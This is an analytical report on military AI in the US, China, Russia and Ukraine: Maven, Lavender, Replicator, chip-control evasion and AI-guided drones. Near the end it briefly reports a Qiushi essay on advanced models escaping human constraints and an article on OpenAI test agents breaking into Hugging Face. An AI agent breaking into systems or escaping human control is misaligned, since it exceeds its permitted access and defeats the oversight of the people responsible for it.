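The team met Work's deadline of getting AI into the field by the end of 2017, deploying it in Somalia. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that the special operators there thought the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped at least once, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes during a raid whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had described "strong praise" from users and "frankly incredible success". Manson's account deserves more weight because it draws on hundreds of interviews and explains what happened after the software arrived. The errors probably did limited harm at this stage, because the software only marked objects on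 a screen and users could switch it off.

Google supplied some of the algorithms. In 2018 more than 3,100 people signed an internal letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", The New York Times reported. Google decided not to renew its contract. Days later it published a set of principles and offered to keep working with the military on matters such as health care for veterans, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. In its *AI Principles*, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

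The Pentagon lost Google as a supplier because of the protest, but the project went on. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Palantir, a data analytics firm that had worked on a display for Maven since 2018, became the main contractor, and its prototype grew into the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract at over $1 billion by May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget.

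One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the protest at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras. Maven had no part in that strike. His claim could be true, but it is speculative, because the early software was often wrong and he assumes that the people ordering the strike would have trusted a correct warning.

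Google withdrew its promise in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. This is the clearest case of a safeguard from these years being dropped by someone who cited rivalry. However, the promise was voluntary, and Google also pointed to how much the technology had changed since 2018. The company may also have had a commercial reason, to win defence contracts.

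### From trials to war: Ukraine and Gaza

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 turned small trials into mass use. Ukrainian soldiers, short of guns and money, attacked Russian positions with hobbyists' racing drones, which in time became deadlier than artillery. Remote-controlled boats pinned down Russia's Black Sea fleet. People steered most of these machines. Some drones later gained autonomous functions, but they first changed the war because they were cheap and Ukraine had a great many of them.

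AI had a larger part in finding targets. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to send the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", each giving a location, an elevation and a time. The corps kept the locations slightly imprecise and avoided the word "target", so as not to imply that the United States was itself fighting Russia. It sent 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

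At that pace human approval can become a formality. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. Horowitz and Kahn hold that such software is not a weapons system, and Directive 3000.09 treats it the same way, so Maven did not need the senior review. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its main evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures speed and labour but does not show how many of the targets were correct.

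The most serious allegations about decision-support systems came from Gaza. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army needed a steady supply of new targets to sustain its rate of bombing. That November, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") recommended buildings to strike. A second article by Abraham, *'Lavender'* (April 2024), drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and described software that rated people by how likely they were to be militants. According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and the army knew from a check that it was wrong about 10% of the time. They said some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

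If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the list was not a count of people attacked. The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law.

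In both accounts, software proposed targets and a person decided, so by the usual definition there was a human in the loop. The accounts disagree about how far the person relied on the software, and no outside body has been able to examine the records. The officers were anonymous but gave detailed and largely matching testimony, while the army had an obvious interest in denying it. Rivalry between states explains little here, because the officers said the pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets for the war, and Hamas had no comparable system for the army to match.

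### Replicator

Replicator was the clearest American reaction to China in this period. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised directive in January 2023, announced the programme that August. It aimed to field thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, by August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the systems were meant to offset the Chinese army's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and officials also cited the lessons of Ukraine. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in the first year, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. It chose systems including the Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 drone.

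Replicator missed its target. T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase, told a seminar in August 2025 that it had delivered "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were being produced, MeriTalk reported. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Two months before the deadline, Hegseth had testified to "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, a claim that Responsible Statecraft later contrasted with the result. In August 2025 a new task force took over the programme's second phase, which buys defences against small drones, and the first purchase followed in January 2026.

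In *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history, Replicator's founders Hicks and Sherman attribute the Pentagon's slowness in buying new technology to late budgets, fragile supply chains, poor contract management and services that preferred crewed aircraft. Since 2011 the Pentagon had spent almost five years in total on stopgap funding, which largely froze money where it was. That they do not blame safeguards suggests these did not hold Replicator back, but it is not conclusive, because Hicks would be unlikely to blame a directive she had signed. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt, who had no such stake, also told Congress in 2023 that the buying system could not meet Replicator's timetable.

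Hicks and Sherman cite the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan as an example of what urgency can achieve. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the trucks used only proven technology. Testing during production is riskier with autonomous drones, because engineers are still learning how they fail.

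Replicator also shows how rivalry can weaken congressional oversight without any change to the rules. The Pentagon withheld details of the drones for operational security, to keep them from Beijing, and members of Congress then complained that they could not find out enough to oversee the programme.

### Which came first, the rules or the weapons

By the end of 2024 the United States had several safeguards for military AI, and their timing depended largely on the kind of system.

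| Safeguard | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | Decades after automated ship guns, but before AI-guided drones spread |
| The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | About two years after Maven reached Somalia |
| Revised directive | January 2023 | Seven months before Replicator |
| US declaration on responsible military AI | November 2023 | After Maven had helped to find targets in Ukraine |
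| Yearly report to Congress on autonomous weapons | December 2024 | After the Pentagon had chosen Replicator's first drones |

Rules for autonomous weapons mostly came before the new generation of machines. The United States and China also tried to act early in 2024, when they made a nonbinding pledge to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty. Neither China nor Russia had joined the American declaration when Bajak reported on it in November 2023.

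The Pentagon had been using Maven, a decision-support system, in the field for about two years before it adopted principles that covered it. Those principles call for AI to be "reliable" and "traceable", and to be tested throughout its life, but they did not bring software like Maven under the senior review.

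## China's programmes from the September 2025 parade through 2026

Xi Jinping watched the September 2025 parade in Beijing with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. Besides the drones built to fly with fighter jets, the army showed uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In the article that The Indian Express carried, American officials told reporters that the Pentagon's programme lagged, but did not say whether they meant the aircraft's design, the number built or the number in service.

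Chinese military media have described simulator training that prepares air force pilots to work with these drones. This goes further than displaying them in a parade, but simulator training can begin before any aircraft is finished. Neither the parade nor the training shows how many drones Chinese factories have delivered or whether a squadron could use them in combat.

Drone swarms seem to be at an earlier stage. Two unnamed American officials told the same reporters that China was developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input. That would be a large advance on the 67 drones that flew in formation at Zhuhai in 2016, but the officials work for a rival government and were describing systems still in development.

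The navy is preparing to carry drones to sea. In December 2024 it launched the *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship whose electromagnetic catapult could send heavy drones off a deck much shorter than an aircraft carrier's. Before it can serve as a drone carrier, the ship also needs aircraft and crews that can operate together.

### How an "intelligentized" campaign would work

Chinese leaders describe their army's modernisation as a move from mechanisation (modern machines) to informatisation (networks and data) and then to intelligentisation (AI and similar technologies). Probasco and colleagues explain that the army is now working on the last two together because, according to its doctrine, the side with better information wins.

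Two concepts describe how the army would use that advantage. In system destruction warfare, it would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the points that hold the enemy's forces together, such as communications, sensors and headquarters. In multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help find those weak points, and commanders would strike them from whichever domain suited best, including space and computer networks.

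China's war plans for Taiwan are not public, but its doctrine and the army's published tenders suggest roughly how it would use the software. Operators would search for American ships and submarines approaching the island with satellites, sonar and drones. Software would then combine the signals, since a faint sonar return is weak evidence until a second sensor supports it. Other programs would identify the data links and command posts whose loss would most disrupt coordination among American forces. Commanders would assign missiles, drones or cyberattacks to these targets, while other units jammed satellite signals and sent faked videos to people in Taiwan. Algorithms would estimate structural damage from drone pictures before the next round of attacks.

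If the software mistook a decoy for a destroyer early in this sequence, every later step would speed up an attack on the decoy, or on a merchant ship in the same place. The United States has good reason to cause such errors, and Probasco and colleagues advise it to invest in deception. Chinese engineers therefore have to test their software against attempts to fool it, which are hard to imitate in peacetime.

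### What the army has asked for

Most of the targeting tenders in the study by Probasco and colleagues concern finding, fixing and tracking targets. Only a few concern damage assessment, which takes much of American analysts' labour. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Several were for help with recognising submarines from sonar data, and others for help with calculating satellite orbits.

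Some of the requests have little to do with weapons. The army wanted software that would combine news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. The researchers warn that if Chinese leaders came to rely on it, the United States would need new ways to signal its intentions in a crisis, because software might assess its statements before any person did. Another tender described a library of faked video, audio and text samples in at least ten languages, for replacing faces in videos. A separate tender was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

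The study does not cover classified work, and the researchers set aside most tenders for robots and autonomous vehicles for later publications. Their sample therefore cannot show whether the army is putting more effort into software that advises people or into weapons that act alone. The researchers invite questions, but the documents are no longer online and are not cited individually, so readers have to take the quotations largely on trust.

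Probasco and colleagues read the short deadlines in these tenders as a sign of prototyping. For small contracts, that seems a better explanation than inadequate testing, since trying out a cheap prototype is itself a kind of test. It would be more worrying if the army sent such prototypes to combat units without a second round of trials, but the tenders don't show what happened after delivery.

According to award notices analysed in CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than either of the other two categories of supplier. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, so military-civil fusion appears to have brought in newcomers. CSET still judges that state-owned companies lead AI procurement. Many tenders require bidders to have been in business for three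 years, which keeps out the youngest firms.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Comparing that figure with these 2,857 awards does not give a reliable measure of growth, because the older sample covers one year and includes purchases by state-owned defence companies as well as by army units.

### DeepSeek and Qwen

The army also wants the general-purpose language models that Chinese companies build for civilians. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick, who also co-wrote the tender study, give examples from three years of procurement documents. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". That May, an army laboratory asked for equipment to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in research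 on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In August another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Other tenders sought DeepSeek models for propaganda and for commanding a group of uncrewed vehicles.

McFaul and Bresnick's evidence supports the claim that many army units have asked for commercial models. It does not support their stronger claim that the army is "actively adopting" these models, and they say they cannot make comprehensive claims about adoption.

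The risks differ greatly between these uses. An analyst can check a doubtful translation against the original, but a model that misreads an order to a group of armed vehicles may do harm before anyone notices. The passages that McFaul and Bresnick quote list what the systems should do but set no limit on their error rates, though the full documents might.

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many of their models, so a military unit can run a copy on its own servers. The company cannot monitor how that copy is used or switch it off. A supplier that keeps its model on its own servers has more power to enforce limits, which is partly why Anthropic's contract terms mattered to the Pentagon.

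### Money and deadlines

The $158 billion estimate that the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, shared with CBS News covers all equipment, so it doesn't show how much was spent on AI. According to an article in The Indian Express, some researchers said Chinese spending on military AI was comparable to American spending. Nobody can check this comparison properly because American spending is spread across many programmes.

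China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as Party leader, according to the Pentagon report quoted by Deseret News (2026). Doubling over about 12 years means growth of roughly 6% a year, well below the 10% annual growth after inflation that Wallace uses to define an arms race. However, announced budgets can omit some military spending, and a small item such as AI can grow much faster than the total.

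The U.S. Department of Defense published that report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), on 23 December 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025)'s summary, China continued in 2024 to invest in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and "information campaigns". The passage covers the year before the parade, so it can't show how far development of the combat drones has progressed.

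The Pentagon considers 2027 more important. It believes China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) recounts that Xi announced the goal for 2027 in October 2020. In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent forces, and of ways to counter them, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

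These dates suggest that China is only partly reacting to American AI. American submarines and satellites influence what the army asks for, but the 2027 deadline concerns Taiwan and predates the recent rush for drones. Chinese officers would still have to meet it if the United States stopped building combat drones.

### How far chip controls slow the army

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the A100, an advanced Nvidia chip, and it has since extended the ban to other chips. In the study behind WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), John Costello concludes that the controls have made it harder for Chinese military buyers to get the chips but have not stopped them. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Of the more than 540 records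 that name a particular chip, 177 name the A100 and 58 name the newer H100.

Costello found failed tenders and shortages, but also several ways the military got around the rules. Some units asked for Nvidia chips inside Chinese-branded servers, which made the purchase look domestic. The army's logistics force signed a deal worth about $2.8 million for computing time on a Chinese supplier's machines, so the army did not have to import chips itself. One cyber unit required servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords, so at least some of the demand was for operations as well as research.

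WireScreen has a commercial interest in a striking result, but others have found similar purchases. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or some $30,000 each, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers often included the chips in large mixed orders, where American regulators would have trouble spotting them. C4ADS believes that academic status hid military ties.

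Advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the army had requested, John Rizzo, a spokesman for Nvidia, told The New York Times. The newspaper took the gap as a sign that Beijing relies at least partly on domestic chips. Rizzo's comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because training a leading model takes far more chips than using one, and an army that leaves the training to companies needs only enough chips to run the model. Three tenders asked for at least eight of Nvidia's H20 chips for a system that could run a full-size DeepSeek model, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*.

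For this reason, controls that slow Chinese AI companies may affect the army more than controls on the army's own purchases. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access to computers abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop this remote access, as UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) describes.

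China cannot quickly replace what it loses. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity that year as the United States. But Huawei's chips are good enough to train large models. *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of them. It also reports that the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave its new model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. His assessment is more persuasive than the article's overall optimism, because a founder has little reason to criticise a new product.

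Beijing treats the controls as a blockade. The Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, has set up a team to help companies acquire or smuggle chips, according to officials cited by Buckley and Barnes in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal*. The controls may well slow China down, as intended, but they have also given it a stronger reason to build its own supply.

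### Purges, inexperience and control from the top

Xi has purged the army's leadership, and investigators are still at work there and in the defence industry. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes simultaneous disruption and progress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar view in November 2026. According to Bill Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the commission concluded that the purges had left power over war more concentrated than at any time since Mao Zedong, while preparations for 2027 continued steadily.

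The purges could speed up or slow down China's adoption of military AI. Leaders who distrust their officers have a reason to want software that recommends decisions or lets headquarters control many weapons directly. But a Party that will not delegate to generals also has a reason not to delegate to machines, especially drones that keep attacking after they lose contact. This reluctance could restrain autonomous weapons more than any published rule does. It has not stopped research, though. The American officials cited in The Indian Express said China was experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own.

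Political control is also a poor substitute for testing. It is meant to keep weapons under the leadership's control, not to check whether they can distinguish a fishing boat from a warship. Purges may make testing worse if engineers and officers who fear investigation are slower to report faults.

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its army has had far fewer chances than Russia's or Ukraine's to learn how its systems fail in combat. Its leaders seem aware of this. James Adams, the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told Congress in 2026 that Beijing was not yet confident the army was ready for a large operation against Taiwan, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's report *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*.

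CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* covers 59 articles that officers, defence engineers and academics published in Chinese journals between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers feared that China's army was behind the American one in developing and fielding AI. In 2025 Pentagon officials thought the United States was behind, at least in combat drones. Both could have been right, since the judgments concern different years and systems, but both sides will feel pressure to hurry if each believes it is behind. Officers and engineers may also overstate a rival's lead to win funding.

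### What China says about the risks

Chinese officials and Party writers discuss the dangers of military AI quite openly. The Indian Express quoted Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, as saying that China had proposed international frameworks for military AI and favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude".

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that armies are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could easily escalate a conflict. International law is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan adds, and leaves unclear who is guilty of a war crime. Qing Yuan also describes signs that the most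 advanced models are already escaping human constraints, and suggests that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival.

An essay in *Qiushi* carries more weight than an academic's opinion because the Party uses the journal to set out its thinking. The description fits what the Chinese army has been asking for, but Qing Yuan names no Chinese weapon or command system.

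Qing Yuan also addresses whether rivalry slows safeguards, blaming "individual countries" for treating AI as a security matter, imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. In Qing Yuan's view, this has reduced trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on controlling military AI. The argument has some merit, since governments that regard each other's AI industries as threats are unlikely to share details of how they test weapons. But it puts all the blame on one side. It also explains only why joint rules are difficult, and China could restrict its own army's systems without anyone's agreement.

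Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), a shorter piece drawn from the essay, calls for long-term dialogue on limits for autonomous weapons. It recommends that countries first build trust by working on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and that each state be free to choose how it governs AI. Starting with less sensitive subjects may be realistic, but it would delay limits on the most dangerous systems while armies are buying them.

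An earlier article on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), discussed how OpenAI's test agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Zhong Yan attributed the break-in partly to America's market-led approach and low attention to safety, and wanted companies to define what an AI agent may decide and to keep records that let people trace its actions. Both measures would suit military command software, but the article addresses companies and civilian regulators.

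### How far any of this binds the army

In early November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such a law could indirectly improve military AI if it made companies test their models more thoroughly before release and army units then downloaded those models.

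Civilian rules are unlikely to govern what the unit does next. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that soldiers run on a closed military network. The army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which makes its own regulations. Beijing has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know who must approve a Chinese autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, or whether officials can waive them to keep up with the United States.

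## Russia, Ukraine and the armies learning from their war, 2025 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine, unlike China, can test new drones and software in combat every day, and both are moving towards autonomy mainly because of jamming. Jamming stops at least half of first-person-view drones before they reach a target, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), which was summarising a Forbes report. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it."

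### From jamming to autonomy

Russian units jam drones in two ways, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with powerful generators disrupt much wider areas. Software can overcome a portable jammer fairly easily if it takes control of the drone before the jammed zone, where the pilot loses contact.

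Wide-area jamming is harder to beat. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was jamming along the front line rather than near the targets, so pilots struggled to keep contact with drones they had just launched (Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025). A pilot who has lost the video feed cannot pick a target for the software to follow. The drone then has to navigate by comparing its camera images with stored maps, and it may have to find its own target too.

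Both armies have adapted by using decoys and camouflage to fool the software, so developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage. Civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, have also hung plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise the shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* ("AI chose the target itself, three dead").

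Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. From mid-2024 Russia used growing numbers of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and Ukraine hurried to catch up. The pilot keeps control until impact. The cable is heavy and limits the drone's range and payload, but it worked at a time when guidance software often did not. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

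### Terminal guidance, step by step

VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used guidance systems, turns an ordinary first-person-view drone into a semi-autonomous weapon. According to CSIS, the pilot starts a mission by entering a PIN, which prevents Russians who capture the drone from using its targeting. The pilot then flies towards the target area while watching a signal meter on the screen. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

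Near the target, the pilot searches the video by eye, decides what to hit and locks on. The software then flies the final dive. As long as the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course slightly, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank.

A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and works in a similar way. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

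These systems can fail at every stage. The drone may never get close enough for the pilot to see anything. CSIS reports that the software locks on from about 1 kilometre in combat and from 2 kilometres in good conditions. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told reporters that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. The longer ranges may reflect better cameras or clearer weather.

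A drone can also lose its lock on a target. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. Even a good lock only brings the drone within what operators call a "reasonable" radius of the target, which may be close enough to disable a tank but not to destroy it.

The most serious failure for anyone near the target is that the software keeps attacking after the situation has changed. If soldiers surrender or a civilian car pulls up after the link is lost, the pilot cannot see this or stop the drone.

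### What the hit rates measure

Guidance is usually said to raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS took these figures from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and companies. Other estimates put the starting rate higher, including one from a Ukrainian official whom The Christian Science Monitor cited in 2024.

| Who gave the estimate | Without guidance | With guidance |
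|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% on most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
| Ukrainian official cited by The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |

The benefit of guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. A beginner who hits one time in ten needs an average of ten drones per hit, but only one or two if guidance raises the hit rate to 75%. An expert who hits half the time needs only two without guidance. This may be why the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, quoted by Euromaidan Press, reported mixed results from tests while developers were claiming a hit rate of 80%.

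None of these figures comes from a published trial, and some come from people who sell the modules. It is unclear whether the higher rate is based on every drone launched or only on those that got close enough to lock on. Guidance very probably helps pilots, especially new ones, but how much is uncertain.

Drones are estimated to cause about 70% of Russian casualties. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, similarly attributes 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems to short-range drones, according to *Engines of war*. Both estimates count all drones, with or without AI, so neither shows the effect of AI. Of almost 2 million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only about 10,000, or roughly one in 200, definitely had AI guidance, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

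### What Russian wreckage proves

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) is the best public account of Russia's systems. It draws on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Russia's enemy, though the physical evidence from the drones is hard to dispute.

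A Lancet operator told Russian television that operators can switch on a feature called "Ira" in the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". Bondar traces the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, also sells for civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure. People on the ground pick the target from a reconnaissance drone's video before the Lancet attacks, so on this evidence the weapon is semi-autonomous. ZALA Aero's publicity suggests greater autonomy, crediting the Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person was steering the Lancet.

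Basic guidance has become ordinary even on cheap drones such as the Molniya. Volunteers first built this plywood and foam drone in garages for about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet, and the state later paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced version now carries software that tracks a target the operator has chosen. The software follows whatever moving shape stands out from the background and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

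Russia's V2U strike drone is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, a Jetson Orin (a small Nvidia computer made for robots) and the object-recognition program YOLOv5. The V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 also had mobile-phone modems. According to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*, an operator could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. Those recovered that October and November had no modem.

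Nobody can steer or call off a drone that has no modem, but such a drone may still be flying to a fixed point, as an old-fashioned cruise missile can, rather than choosing its own target. Bondar concludes from the missing modem, the computer, the software and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. That seems a fair reading, but the behaviour is the weakest evidence for it. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

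Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings, which would let them fly as a group without radio, but says this cannot be confirmed. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that software can learn to spot a howitzer because little else looks like one, but that civilian vehicles are harder. Both armies drive to the front in them, and a drone could hardly identify them as military unless it saw soldiers climb in.

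Russia has put similar computers into long-range weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainians shot down an MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone, and found a Jetson Orin computer inside. A Ukrainian general called the drone "a digital predator" that picks its own targets, TechSpot reported. But the wreck also contained a radio modem, so the hardware alone doesn't prove that the drone was acting without human control. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported the same kind of computer in a new cruise missile, the S-71M.

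### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Better evidence came from an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian drone exploded near a filling station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the wreckage. The drone had no antenna for remote control. Its computer was not encrypted, and investigators found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The drone apparently headed for a tank but failed to get round a building.

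Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. It denied selling the product in Russia and said it could not track every unit resellers handle. Nvidia did not confirm the account of the software, which comes from the Ukrainian side and the experts the newspaper consulted.

Russian operators had sent the drone to that filling station, but the software chose what to hit there. As with the tank swarm, the Pentagon's definition is ambiguous about whether this makes it an autonomous weapon. The drone was semi-autonomous if choosing the station counts as selecting a target group, and autonomous if the operators only chose a place for it to search. The second reading fits better, because the code listed categories of object and nobody could confirm the final choice.

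Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Ukrainians have since found several similar drones that killed nobody, according to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* ("Russian AI-controlled drone killed three civilians"). Russia may be extending the approach to cheaper drones. In July 2026, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer.

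### Russia's units, factories and chips

Russia's large state-backed projects have done worse than its small garage workshops. Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones, had promised since 2021 that one operator would direct a swarm. Bondar found no evidence that the company ever fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

Russia's defence ministry learned to copy volunteers. In August 2024 it founded Rubicon, a drone unit that absorbed experienced volunteer pilots, fights at the front and trains others. Ukrainian soldiers noticed a sudden improvement in Russian tactics, with more attacks on antennas, satellite terminals and supply routes. In 2025 Russia created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its leading formation. Ordinary recruits get much less training, and some contract soldiers reach the front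 after three weeks in total.

Moscow reportedly put 243 billion roubles, about $3 billion, into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024. By 2030 it wants to build 130,000 larger drones a year and to raise the country's AI computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, roughly fourteenfold. But the Institute for the Study of War thinks that tighter state control may discourage the volunteers who produced many of the best ideas. Russian developers adapt open-weight AI models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek rather than trying to match the leading American and Chinese ones.

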